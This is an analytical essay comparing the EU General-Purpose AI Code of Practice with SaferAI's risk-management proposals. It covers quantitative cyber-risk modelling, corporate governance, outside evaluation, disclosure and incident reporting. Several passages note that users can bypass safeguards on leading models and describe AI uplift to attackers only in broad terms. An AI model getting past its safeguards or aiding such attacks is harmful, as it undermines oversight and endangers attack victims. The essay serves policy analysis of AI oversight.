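SaferAI had argued for harm scenarios before the first draft, so the drafters could have taken the idea from its work or, equally, from the nuclear industry, which has long used such models.

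As Ziosi and colleagues summarise Measure 3.4, the required estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the company may present it as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. In the worked example, a company could report a risk of 4.9% without the model and 13.9% with it, or it could describe both as "unlikely", which would hide that the model had nearly tripled the risk.

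The Code therefore partly meets SaferAI's preference for numerical estimates, since every signatory has to estimate risks but none has to use numbers. Ziosi and colleagues point out that established risk-management standards already recognise the same three kinds of measure, so the drafters could have based this part of the Code on one of those standards without reading any of SaferAI's work.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March, made a common standard for estimating risks less likely. It dropped the performance indicators that the second draft had attached to its measures and sharpened the reporting duties instead. The chairs told participants not to expect any indicators in the final version. Such indicators could have specified what a good estimate looks like. Without them, each company chooses a method and defends it to the AI Office.

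### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The Code requires risk estimates but does not provide a method for making them, so SaferAI has tried to provide one. It began with a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, published in March 2025 while the Code was still in draft. The pilot used expert judgement to link scores on a single benchmark to one factor in a risk model. It cites as precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses the same technique to estimate risks at power plants.

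The full attempt followed in December, after the Code was finished. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They graded attackers on a five-level scale from RAND that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states.

| Scenario | Attacker's level | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Deceives staff with fraudulent emails |
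| Data breach | 2 | Buys stolen passwords, takes data and demands money |
| Sale of access | 2 | Steals login details with malware and sells them |
| Denial of service | 3 | Floods a target with traffic until it stops working |
| Ransomware, small firms | 3 | Exploits a flaw in a public-facing application, copies the data and locks it |
| Ransomware, large firms | 3 | The same |
| Sabotage, small facilities | 4 | Moves from the office network into industrial controls |
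| Sabotage, large facilities | 4 | The same |
| Espionage | 5 | Steals secrets with malware that keeps changing its form |

Each model multiplies four factors to give the expected damage in dollars a year:

risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, as in the worked example. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining first access or moving through a network. Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. This accounts for some of the dependence between steps, which multiplying standalone probabilities would ignore.

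The researchers first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using threat reports, case studies and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve a particular benchmark task. They used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

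Benchmarks are useful because experts need to link scores to risk only once. When a new AI model comes out, its scores can go straight into the existing risk model. But once models can solve every task, the scores can't show any further increase in danger.

#### Estimates from people and from a language model

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate these changes, and nine accepted. For each figure, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The group then discussed its disagreements in an online workshop, and everyone estimated again. The researchers used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. It has ten factors and five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert had up to 50 sets of estimates to make.

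For the other eight they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, with prompts describing five imaginary specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also ran the model on the small-firm ransomware scenario to compare it with the nine people.

The human experts and the language model gave similar probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply through the risk model, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth, so comparing them can't show whether the language model is accurate.

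The experts' answers did not always fit the method's assumptions. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without AI. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. The language model was also inconsistent. It sometimes predicted less risk from a model that could solve harder tasks, although its instructions specified that such a model could solve the easier ones too.

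#### What the models found

State-of-the-art AI as of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest in phishing, where the reasons generated by the language model included personalised emails and quick research on victims. The estimated risks would be considerably higher still if AI could solve every task in both benchmarks.

No single factor explained the increases. To divide the credit, the researchers compared the logarithms of the changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubles the chance of success and raises attempts per attacker by a fifth. Risk rises by a factor of 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, and the share due to better attacks is

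log 2 ÷ log 2.4 ≈ 79%

with the other 21% due to more frequent ones. In SaferAI's results the largest share fell to different factors in different scenarios, though never to the number of attempts per attacker. Nor did AI consistently favour either novices or skilled attackers.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The language model reasoned that current tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The researchers also trace part of the drop to how it expressed uncertainty. They calculated the average of many estimates with the formula

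mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the original range for some quantity is 10 to 90, with 20 most likely. The mean is (10 + 4 × 20 + 90) ÷ 6 = 30. If the language model keeps 20 as the most likely value but gives a range of 15 to 25, the mean falls to 20, which lowers the estimated risk by a third. Such drops in several factors can cancel out a real increase, so the two negative results are poor evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

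#### How much weight they can bear

Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think comparisons are more useful, such as which step of an attack AI helps with most. Comparisons also need care, because neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing depends on. This makes the benchmarks least relevant to the scenario with the largest increase.

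The risk models produce higher estimates because they assume that no safeguards limit attackers' access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities and that defenders do not adapt. The researchers argue that users could still bypass the safeguards on leading AI models and that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster than defenders. But because the risk models leave out safeguards, a company could not use them as published to show that its safeguards bring a risk below a limit, which is the main purpose of estimation in SaferAI's framework. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

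Rare disasters have the opposite effect, because experts find it hard to picture an attack that costs a thousand times more than usual, and one such attack can outweigh years of ordinary losses. The researchers recommend modelling these extremes separately in future. They also caution that the nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, which is the figure a company most needs when deciding whether to release a model.

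### How far estimation can go

Ziosi and colleagues give a broader view of what remains unsolved. Marta Ziosi, the lead author, was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on risk assessment, and her co-authors include Papadatos and James Gealy of SaferAI. Because the paper came out after the Code, it shows that SaferAI staff have worked with one of the Code's drafters, but not that they did so while she was drafting it.

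They say risk modelling for advanced AI is at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries. Researchers have not agreed on how to make the models comprehensive enough, particularly when risks affect one another and there is little history to learn from. It is also unclear how to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and experiments with human users into one estimate. They note that the Code gives examples of acceptable formats but no specific guidance on presenting an estimate so that it is useful for a decision and still honest about uncertainty.

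Progress is likely to be uneven across the four required risks. Cyberattacks are the easiest to estimate, because they happen constantly and cost money. Biological attacks are rare, but Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that the recent absence of attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk. Loss of control has no comparable record. Manipulation is hard to measure because some of its effects, such as a loss of public trust, spread gradually and have no obvious unit. Ziosi and colleagues add that discrimination and other violations of rights are hard to estimate clearly, even in words or broad bands. The risks that critics wanted added to the required list are therefore among those for which Measure 3.4 would work least well.

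Broad bands may suit some of these risks better than SaferAI's point-by-point probabilities. Murray and colleagues describe an alternative method by Wisakanto and others that sorts likelihood and severity into bands, which can span a factor of ten or more. A company using it would claim less precision and need fewer judgements from experts. But a change like the one in the worked example, from 4.9% to 13.9%, might not move the risk into a different band.

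Another advantage of numerical predictions, according to Murray and colleagues, is that later events can test them. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some kind of attack by ten, and recorded losses stay flat, the model needs revising. This test is weaker for cyberattacks because victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, criminals rarely disclose their failures, and ransom payments vary widely from year to year. The records would therefore reveal a tenfold error much sooner than a twofold one.

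## Who answers for risk inside the company

An estimate of risk is useful only if somebody in the company has both the authority and the motive to act on it. Banks and many other large firms divide this work between three groups of people, an arrangement known as the three lines of defence:

- The first line runs the business. Its managers take the risks and have to keep them under control.
- The second line advises those managers, challenges their decisions and monitors the risks. A chief risk officer often leads it.
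- The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both other groups and reports to the board.

The Bank for International Settlements calls risk management, compliance and internal audit "control functions" and defines them by their independence from management. The Financial Stability Board describes another safeguard, a board committee that advises on how much risk to take and oversees how senior managers carry out the firm's risk strategy.

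### One release decision

Suppose a company plans to release a model that scored just below the company's threshold in a test of hacking ability. The head of product owns the risk, so she has to show that the safeguards are good enough, and she answers for it if they fail.

The chief risk officer has no sales targets. He looks into the test and finds that the testers had only two days and no extra software tools, so the true score may be above the threshold. He asks for another week. If the head of product refuses, he can take the disagreement to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

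The auditor takes no part in the decision. Three months later she examines the company's last ten releases and finds that in four of them the risk team received the test results only after the company had announced the launch date. She reports this to the board, which can change the procedure.

If the head of product also served as chief risk officer, probably nobody would ask for the extra week. Even if she were honest, she would be judging a test that decides whether she meets her own deadline. If the chief risk officer also did the audit, he would be reviewing a procedure he had designed. And if the auditor reported to the head of product, her finding would go to the person with the most reason to ignore it.

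Some invented figures show how much independence is worth. Say the head of product overlooks one serious problem in five, and an independent risk officer overlooks one in five of those she missed. The share that gets past both is

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If one person does both jobs, 20% of problems get through. If the risk officer works for the head of product and drops half of the objections he would otherwise raise, he lets through 60% of the problems she missed, so 12% get through overall (0.2 × 0.6). He then provides only half the benefit he would if he raised all his objections.

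Extra checks can also make people careless. If the head of product relies on the risk officer to catch her mistakes and starts to overlook two problems in five, the share they both miss doubles to 8%, even though he is fully independent.

### SaferAI's version

Campos and colleagues propose much the same division of work, without calling it the three lines of defence. Senior managers each own particular risks, and a senior committee makes decisions about risk. The managers follow set rules for deciding whether to go ahead and a procedure for getting a quick decision when a risk changes suddenly.

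The chief risk officer is responsible for the risk-management process but owns no risks. Without one, Campos and colleagues expect deadlines and performance targets to take priority over safety. A central risk team supports the officer by tracking risks, questioning managers' reasoning and preparing information for the board.

The board is responsible for oversight, usually through an audit or risk committee, because it alone sits above senior management and is expected to think longer term. A separate body can do a similar job, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Campos and colleagues cite as an example. Internal auditors may investigate anything in the company and report to the board's audit committee. External auditors supply expertise that the company lacks. Campos and colleagues warn that risk management without regular independent checks can become "purely performative".

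SaferAI also wants the company to keep a risk register, which links these roles to the thresholds in the rest of SaferAI's method. For each risk, the register could list the owner, the level of risk before and after mitigation, the key risk and control indicators, and a plan with deadlines and resources.

The last component is culture, which matters because people far below senior management create risks and are the first to notice them. Campos and colleagues want staff to feel able to raise concerns, to be able to report problems anonymously, and to see their leaders take safety seriously. They point out that managers at every level have an incentive to pass on good news, so little of the bad news may reach the top. For example, if each of four levels passed on 70% of the bad news, the chief executive would hear about 24% of it (0.7⁴).

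### What the Code requires

Commitment 8 of the Code covers responsibilities, resources and culture. In Measure 8.1, Samwald and colleagues list four responsibilities that every signatory must assign:

- oversight of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk;
- ownership, which means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents;
- support and monitoring;
- assurance, which means telling the board or another independent body whether the company's measures are adequate.

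The company decides how to divide these responsibilities among its board, executives, operational teams and auditors. The measure also describes a more specific arrangement. Under the Code, a company that adopts all of this arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have complied. The chief risk officer appears only in this optional arrangement, as an example of a job title.

The rule that keeps the risk officer independent is also in the optional part. Under it, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. A signatory that gave both jobs to one person would lose the presumption but could still try to persuade the AI Office that its responsibilities were clear and suited to its structure.

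| SaferAI's proposal | What the Code requires | What the optional arrangement adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior manager who owns each risk | Somebody owns the risks | The owners are executives who run research or product, and they delegate to managers | Taken up in part |
| A senior management committee for risk decisions | Nothing | Nothing | Not taken up |
| A chief risk officer who owns no risks | Somebody supports and monitors risk management | An executive who does not run research or product | Taken up in part |
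| A central risk team | Adequate resources for everyone with a role | Nothing | Taken up in part |
| Board oversight | A role for the board or another independent body | A specific board committee or independent body | Taken up |
| Internal and external audit | Internal assurance, and external assurance as appropriate | An internal audit function or equivalent | Taken up in part |
| A culture of speaking up | Promotion of a healthy risk culture | Nothing | Taken up in part |

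The final text of the Code assigns ownership of risks by line of business and allows an audit committee with other duties to handle oversight. Campos made these requirements sound stricter when he told his audience that the Code mandates an executive for each risk and a committee that focuses only on risk.

Ownership by line of business can leave gaps. Suppose a model becomes able to help with biological weapons after the research division trains it on more chemistry and the product division connects it to a search tool. Each division's head could think the other was responsible for the danger. Under SaferAI's version, one manager would own biological risk however it arose. But that manager might lack the power to stop the work that creates the risk, which the risk's owner has under the Code's version.

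Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information, and computing power. Computing power is specific to AI, because a safety team cannot test a large model without computing time that researchers also want. SaferAI's governance proposals do not mention computing power. The measure sets no minimum for any of the four resources and requires only that they be appropriate to the risks.

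Small and medium-sized companies can qualify for the presumption more easily. One board member can oversee risk instead of a committee, and the person who monitors risk does not have to be separate from research and product. A periodic review by the board can replace internal audit.

### Whether the governance rules came from SaferAI

SaferAI had a better-documented opportunity to influence this commitment than any other, because Murray belonged to the working group that drafted it. Its published work could not have been the source of the commitment's basic structure, since most of that structure was already in the second draft, which predates SaferAI's February 2025 paper.

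In that draft, the chairs asked companies to divide responsibility among the people whose work produces systemic risk, those who oversee and support risk management, and those who provide independent assurance. The possible performance indicators in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included a chief risk officer and a board committee with its own internal auditors, "in line with the Three Lines model". The draft cited the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, for the model. Commitment 8 of the final text keeps the structure but no longer names the model.

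The chairs also explained that they had added indicators and voluntary measures since November because stakeholders had suggested stronger oversight, including internal audit and a healthy risk culture. Both ideas are in SaferAI's February paper, and Murray may well have been one of these stakeholders. But the chairs named nobody. Hundreds of others had also responded to the first draft, and anyone with experience of corporate governance could have made the same two suggestions.

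The timing fits better for risk owners and a separate risk officer. The December draft did not use the word "ownership" for the management of risk, and it did not expressly bar the risk officer from running research or product. Campos and colleagues recommended both roles in February, and both are in the final text, so the drafters could have taken either from the paper. But both are also long-established practice. Campos and colleagues themselves cite corporate guidance from 2017 for risk ownership, and a separate risk officer follows directly from the three-lines model that the chairs had already adopted.

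The drafters also drew on EU law in the second draft, taking the term "management body" from Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to have a compliance function independent of their operations.

Commitment 8 lacks the most recognisable parts of SaferAI's proposal: a senior management committee for risk decisions, a risk register and an owner for each risk. Campos's surprise at this section would also be odd if his organisation had supplied much of it, although he may have been surprised only that it was kept.

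Murray therefore probably contributed to the discussion, and may have improved the wording or helped keep the structure in the text. The match between the two documents adds very little to that evidence, because experienced drafters would very likely have included the same roles without SaferAI.

### Risk culture from draft to draft

The December draft only encouraged companies to promote a healthy risk culture. The third draft, which the European Commission published in March, made this part of the commitment itself, and it was still part of the commitment in July.

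The final Measure 8.3 also requires companies to take appropriate steps so that the people responsible for risk approach it in a "reasoned and balanced" way. It gives examples of a healthy culture: leaders explain the company's framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, risk assessors are independent enough to be unbiased, and employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

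Campos said the final wording on culture was much weaker than the initial text, and doubted whether anyone could enforce it. The December draft does not support his first claim, since it made the whole subject voluntary. It did propose rewards for cautious behaviour and for flagging risks internally, an idea that later disappeared. He may have been thinking of the detailed measures in the March draft, or of wording he saw during the process.

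Enforcement will be difficult. Employees who are afraid to speak up may not admit it in a survey, even an anonymous one. The AI Office would learn more from a case in which someone objected to a release and the company could show what it did next.

### Whistleblower protection from draft to draft

Whistleblower protection became weaker with each new version from December onwards:

| | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
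|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A separate commitment | A separate commitment | Three examples under risk culture |
| Reporting inside the company | Secure channels, acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months | No mention | Staff use the channels and the company acts on reports |
| Retaliation | Protection against all forms | None against workers who inform the AI Office or national authorities about systemic risks | None in any form, including dismissal, legal action or a bad evaluation |
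| Telling staff | Information on how to report, and on an AI Office mailbox if one existed | A yearly reminder of the mailbox, if one existed | A yearly reminder of the company's own policy |

The July wording on retaliation is broad. It covers anyone with reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and it lists more kinds of retaliation than the earlier drafts. But the Code joins its examples of how to promote a healthy risk culture with "and/or", so a signatory can do so in other ways without promising any of this. CSET correctly presents the yearly reminder and the promise not to retaliate as examples. Campos exaggerates a little when he says that whistleblowing "died" in the last draft, but he is right that it is no longer a duty under the Code. The Code therefore adopts only part of SaferAI's proposal for anonymous reporting without retaliation.

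The December commitment mostly restated the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, so employees lost fairly little when it was dropped. The March version was shorter but in one way more valuable, because it would have protected anyone who told the authorities about a systemic risk, even if the company had broken no law. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to people who report infringements of the Act, so an employee who reports a dangerous capability that breaks no rule may have no protection.

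No public source confirms Campos's tentative suspicion of company pressure, and there is also a possible legal explanation. The December commitment rested on Article 87, while the final Code is a guide to complying with Articles 53 and 55. Lawyers could have objected that whistleblowing was outside the Code's scope, whatever the companies wanted. Both explanations may be true, since a company that disliked the commitment would have had good reason to use the legal argument.

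The chairs seem to have considered whistleblower protection important. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they refer to "challenging legal constraints" on the drafting and name whistleblower protection as a gap in EU law. They ask the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, with anonymous communication and the same rights whistleblowers have when reporting to a national authority. That would replace part of what the Code lost, but it would not by itself commit a company to not retaliating against whistleblowers.

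### Better decisions or more paperwork

Lehman Brothers had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when it collapsed in 2008. That gives reason to doubt this model of risk management, though it does not show that the bank would have done better without those roles. International supervisors have kept the model, and the FSB's definition of an independent risk function includes recommending how to reduce risks as well as reporting on them. Their support does not prove that the model works.

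AI companies have had similar trouble turning formal arrangements into action. In 2023, several promised the White House that they would let outsiders report vulnerabilities. According to Campos, someone later tested the addresses the companies had set up for this. Some companies answered, but as far as he remembered, almost none fixed the problems. He put this down to priorities rather than hostility to safety. Nobody with enough staff or authority was required to act on the messages.

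Formal authority over the chief executive may not be enough either. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back and most of the directors who had removed him were due to leave. The episode shows that directors can struggle to enforce a decision that employees and investors oppose. It did not test the board's judgement about risk, because the board had not accused him of releasing an unsafe model.

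Anthropic removed its commitment on insider threats just before it released Claude 4, and this case is harder to interpret. Campos suspected that the company had found the commitment too hard to meet in time, though he preferred a changed commitment to a broken one. The written commitment had some effect, since the company had to revise it publicly, but it did not delay the release.

The three-lines structure is most likely to matter when a risk officer can delay a launch without losing their job. The Code does not require this power, but Measure 1.3 gives the AI Office a way to look for its effects. At least once a year after a model's release, a signatory must assess whether it has followed its own framework, record any failures and the reasons for them, and plan how to prevent more. Under Measure 10.1, it must also record its key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. If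 a company has released ten models and has no record of a serious objection to any of them, the AI Office could reasonably ask whether the risk officer has ever raised one.

The December draft called for these assessments every six months and required the company to report them to the board. Measure 1.3 no longer specifies who must see the results, but a company that follows the optional arrangement in Measure 8.1 would still have someone reporting to the board on whether its risk management is adequate.

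### What signatories have put in writing

Some signatories had parts of this structure before the Code required it. Campos said OpenAI's framework already had quite a bit of internal governance, and even xAI's policy included individual owners for risks. He thought the person in charge of Anthropic's scaling policy probably filled the supporting and monitoring role. He knew of few other frameworks with similar provisions, and was unsure whether the companies that had them carried them out properly.

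SaferAI's governance scores for the largest signatories also differ widely, from 49% for Anthropic to 12% for Google DeepMind. SaferAI's criteria require more than Commitment 8 does, so a low score does not mean a company is breaking the Code. Some companies have since changed their frameworks, but even the fuller 2026 versions do not always make clear who has the authority to decide.

Measure 1.1 requires every signatory's framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The AI Office receives the unredacted text, so it can see more than these reviewers could. The public may get only a summary, so an outsider cannot tell whether Google DeepMind's 12% reflects weak governance or just a short public document.

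## Outside evaluators, public disclosure and incident reports

A thin public document doesn't show whether a developer manages risk well. To find out, outsiders need independent tests of the model, a published account of its risks, or prompt reports of accidents, all of which SaferAI asked for.

Campos and colleagues want independent third parties to vet a developer's test protocols. These evaluators should also have permission and resources to run their own tests and check the developer's results. The developer would promise not to interfere with or suppress their findings.

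The model for disclosure is the annual report of a listed company, which in the United States must describe the risks the company faces and parts of its governance. An AI developer would add the risks its products pose to society. It would also report incidents, either to a regulator or to an association of AI developers such as the Frontier Model Forum. Campos and colleagues call incident reporting vital because AI risks change quickly and errors can stay hidden.

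### Independent tests before and after release

The final Code makes outside testing the default. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It may do without them only if:

- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model; or
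- the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, promptly notified the evaluators it found, and still failed to appoint a qualified one.

A company that looks for an outside evaluator and cannot find one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also explain in its Model Report why it had none.

Evaluators need secure systems, expertise in the risk and experience running such tests, and they must not depend on the company for money, operations or management. The company gives them adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the test, this can include the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

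Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version. The company may not retaliate against them for their tests or for publishing the results, provided they follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding.

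These protections come close to SaferAI's ban on suppressing findings, but they apply only to testing after release. For tests before release, the Model Report must include outside evaluators' reports only as far as confidentiality obligations allow, so an evaluator bound by a strict confidentiality agreement might find something alarming and be unable to tell the public.

The code adopts SaferAI's proposal that third parties run their own tests, but not its proposal that outsiders vet the testing protocols. Nobody outside the company has to approve a test before the company relies on it. The AI Office can examine the test's design afterwards, when it receives the Model Report.

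The company also still chooses its evaluator. Campos said in his talk that evaluators have had very little bargaining power, since a developer can stop working with one whose findings are too negative. He expected the Code to improve this but not fully solve it. The Code's definition of independence rules out financial dependence but does not say how much income from one developer is too much. An evaluation firm with three large clients could reasonably fear losing one.

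### The evaluation duty in the drafts

According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, signatories to the Code's first draft, from November 2024, were to ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment, for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. SaferAI's paper came out three months later, so it cannot have been the source of this provision.

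The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was looser in places. It allowed evaluators to be "internal and/or external", and required outside evaluators to be ready before the final training run only "where appropriate". However, it went further than the final text on the vetting of tests. Signatories would have aimed to have key results on the most severe risks reviewed as thoroughly as a paper submitted to a major machine-learning conference. One possible performance indicator was that half of the evaluations used for the highest risk tier had been reproduced. The final Code still requires tests to be reproducible, but mentions peer review only as one way of showing this.

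The third draft tightened the duty to use outside evaluators. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, complained that the chairs had considerably weakened the safeguards since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Slaughter and May reported in *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* that some industry bodies called the external risk assessments "burdensome". The duty remained in the final text.

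In the last round, the European think tank interface asked for third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. That is the same length as the code's twenty business days. A match this specific is better evidence of influence than a general resemblance, and it points to interface, since SaferAI's paper does not mention a search period. The evidence is still not conclusive, because interface was commenting on a draft and may have been refining something the chairs had already proposed.

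### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report contains:

- the model's design, its past and expected uses, and a specification of how it should behave;
- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the results of its risk modelling, and its risk estimates;
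- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers;
- the safety and security measures in place, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The company may redact only what national security law requires. It must update the report if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. For its most capable models, it normally sends an update at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

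Campos values the specification because a company that has written down what its model should do can recognise when the model fails to do it. He also hoped the deadline would stop companies from releasing models first and documenting them later. He gave Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 as examples, and noted that o3 was already running inside another product before its system card appeared. The Code still lets a company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if it immediately sends an interim version explaining why the risks are acceptable.

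The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The company may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. The summary of a Model Report must describe, at a high level, the risk assessment results and the mitigations, but it need not include the company's numerical estimates.

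Papadatos wrote that companies "must publish" these summaries, but the duty is conditional, as CSET noted. CSET also criticised the chapter for greatly reducing public scrutiny. Papadatos would have preferred full publication, with only dangerous information removed, but he thought the summaries would still be a significant improvement because several companies had not published any safety framework.

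The EU code of practice adopts part of SaferAI's proposal for public disclosure. It follows the governance half least closely, because Measure 10.2 does not require the summary of a framework to explain who is responsible for risk.

Companies may be more willing to disclose alarming risk estimates in confidential reports to a regulator than in public. Campos gave the example of a company estimating a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses its model to kill more than a thousand people. No company would want that figure in a headline, and he doubted that such estimates would appear in the public summaries. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in a confidential estimate. SaferAI argued that risk estimates in nuclear power improved once outsiders could criticise the methods, and under the Code most of that criticism has to come from the AI Office.

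### A large model and a small one

Suppose a company releases two models together, Large and Small. Large scores 80% on a benchmark of general ability and 50% on a benchmark of hacking tasks, and Small scores 65% and 35%. Testing both to the same depth would cost nearly twice as much as testing Large alone, and the company would probably learn little more about Small.

The Code deals with this through "similarly safe or safer" models. The company first puts Large through the full assessment, finds its risks acceptable and sends the AI Office its Model Report. Large can then serve as the reference model, as long as there is no other reason to doubt its safety. Small qualifies for relief if:

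- the company foresees no materially different way for Small to cause harm;
- Small scores no higher than Large on suitable light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. If extra training in hacking raised Small's score to 60%, Small would need a full assessment for cyberattacks but could keep its relief for biological weapons.

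The company then doesn't need outside evaluators for Small before or after release. If Small qualifies for every risk, the company also doesn't need to make routine six-month updates. It doesn't have to publish a summary of Small's Model Report, but it still has to give the AI Office a justification for the comparison.

Campos defended the rule with the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three models of decreasing size. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet and Haiku, most of the effort goes into Opus, the most capable of the three. Murray worried that the rule could become a loophole.

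The text gives some grounds for Murray's worry. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. Light benchmarks may also miss a dangerous skill that a longer test would reveal.

Small increases could also add up. If each new model were 2% more capable than its reference model, and then became the reference for the next, the tenth would be about 22% more capable than the original reference (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). The Code requires a reference model released after the Code's publication to have completed the full assessment, but it is unclear whether a model that skipped parts of the assessment under this relief meets that requirement. The AI Office could close the gap by insisting on a comparison with the last model that outsiders tested.

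The December draft had a narrower version, in which a similar model had to match the earlier one so closely in design, training, capabilities and safeguards that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile. The company used less computing power to train Small, and that alone would probably have disqualified it. A model that qualified would still have been tested, but less thoroughly.

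Campos's argument is more convincing for large advances. A model that clearly outperforms every available reference model cannot qualify for the exemption, so the exemption does not remove outside testing for the models that pose the newest dangers. Murray's concern is more serious for a company that improves its models in many small steps.

### Learning from accidents and near misses

Suppose a pilot lines up with the wrong runway at night, notices in time and lands safely. If she reports it, investigators can compare her account with others and may find that the same lights have confused several crews. The airport can then change the lights before anyone dies. If one such mistake in 100 ends in a crash, investigators have about 99 near misses to learn from for every crash.

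Campos credits this kind of feedback with much of aviation's progress. Engineers at first concentrated on preventing mechanical failures, but learned from incident reports that people caused most accidents, for example by reacting badly under stress or being drunk. The industry then began to measure how crews respond under pressure and to design around their mistakes. Campos hopes incident reports will start a similar process in AI.

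The Code sets a reporting deadline for each type of serious incident, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was directly or indirectly involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
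| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The EU code of practice gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model. Campos told his audience that the two-day limit would apply if someone used the model to penetrate critical infrastructure, but a break-in that disrupted nothing would more likely fall under the five-day limit.

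The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also look for incidents in places such as police reports, the news and social media, rather than wait for complaints.

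One recital states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Aviation similarly protects people who report mistakes, because they may otherwise keep quiet.

The code includes the incident reporting that SaferAI proposed, but mainly because legislators had already required, in Article 55 of the AI Act, that providers report serious incidents. The drafters added deadlines and details.

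The Code makes less use of near misses than aviation does. Companies must consider them when identifying risks, and sometimes have to update their Model Reports because of one. But no deadline applies to a near miss on its own, and incident reports mention near misses only where they seem connected to a serious incident. The AI Office may therefore never hear about a dangerous failure that a company caught just in time and considered minor.

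Other developers may not hear about an incident either, because reports go to the authorities under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. In aviation, a lesson is most useful when every airline learns it. The AI Office could pass on general warnings, and Measure 2.1 would then require signatories to consider them when identifying risks.

### Models that never go on sale

Papadatos objects that the Code leaves out models a company uses only for its own research, which may have wide access to the company's systems. The text of the Code partly supports this objection. A company must complete its full assessment before it places a model on the market, and its Model Report is due by then, so neither deadline applies to a model that is never placed on the market.

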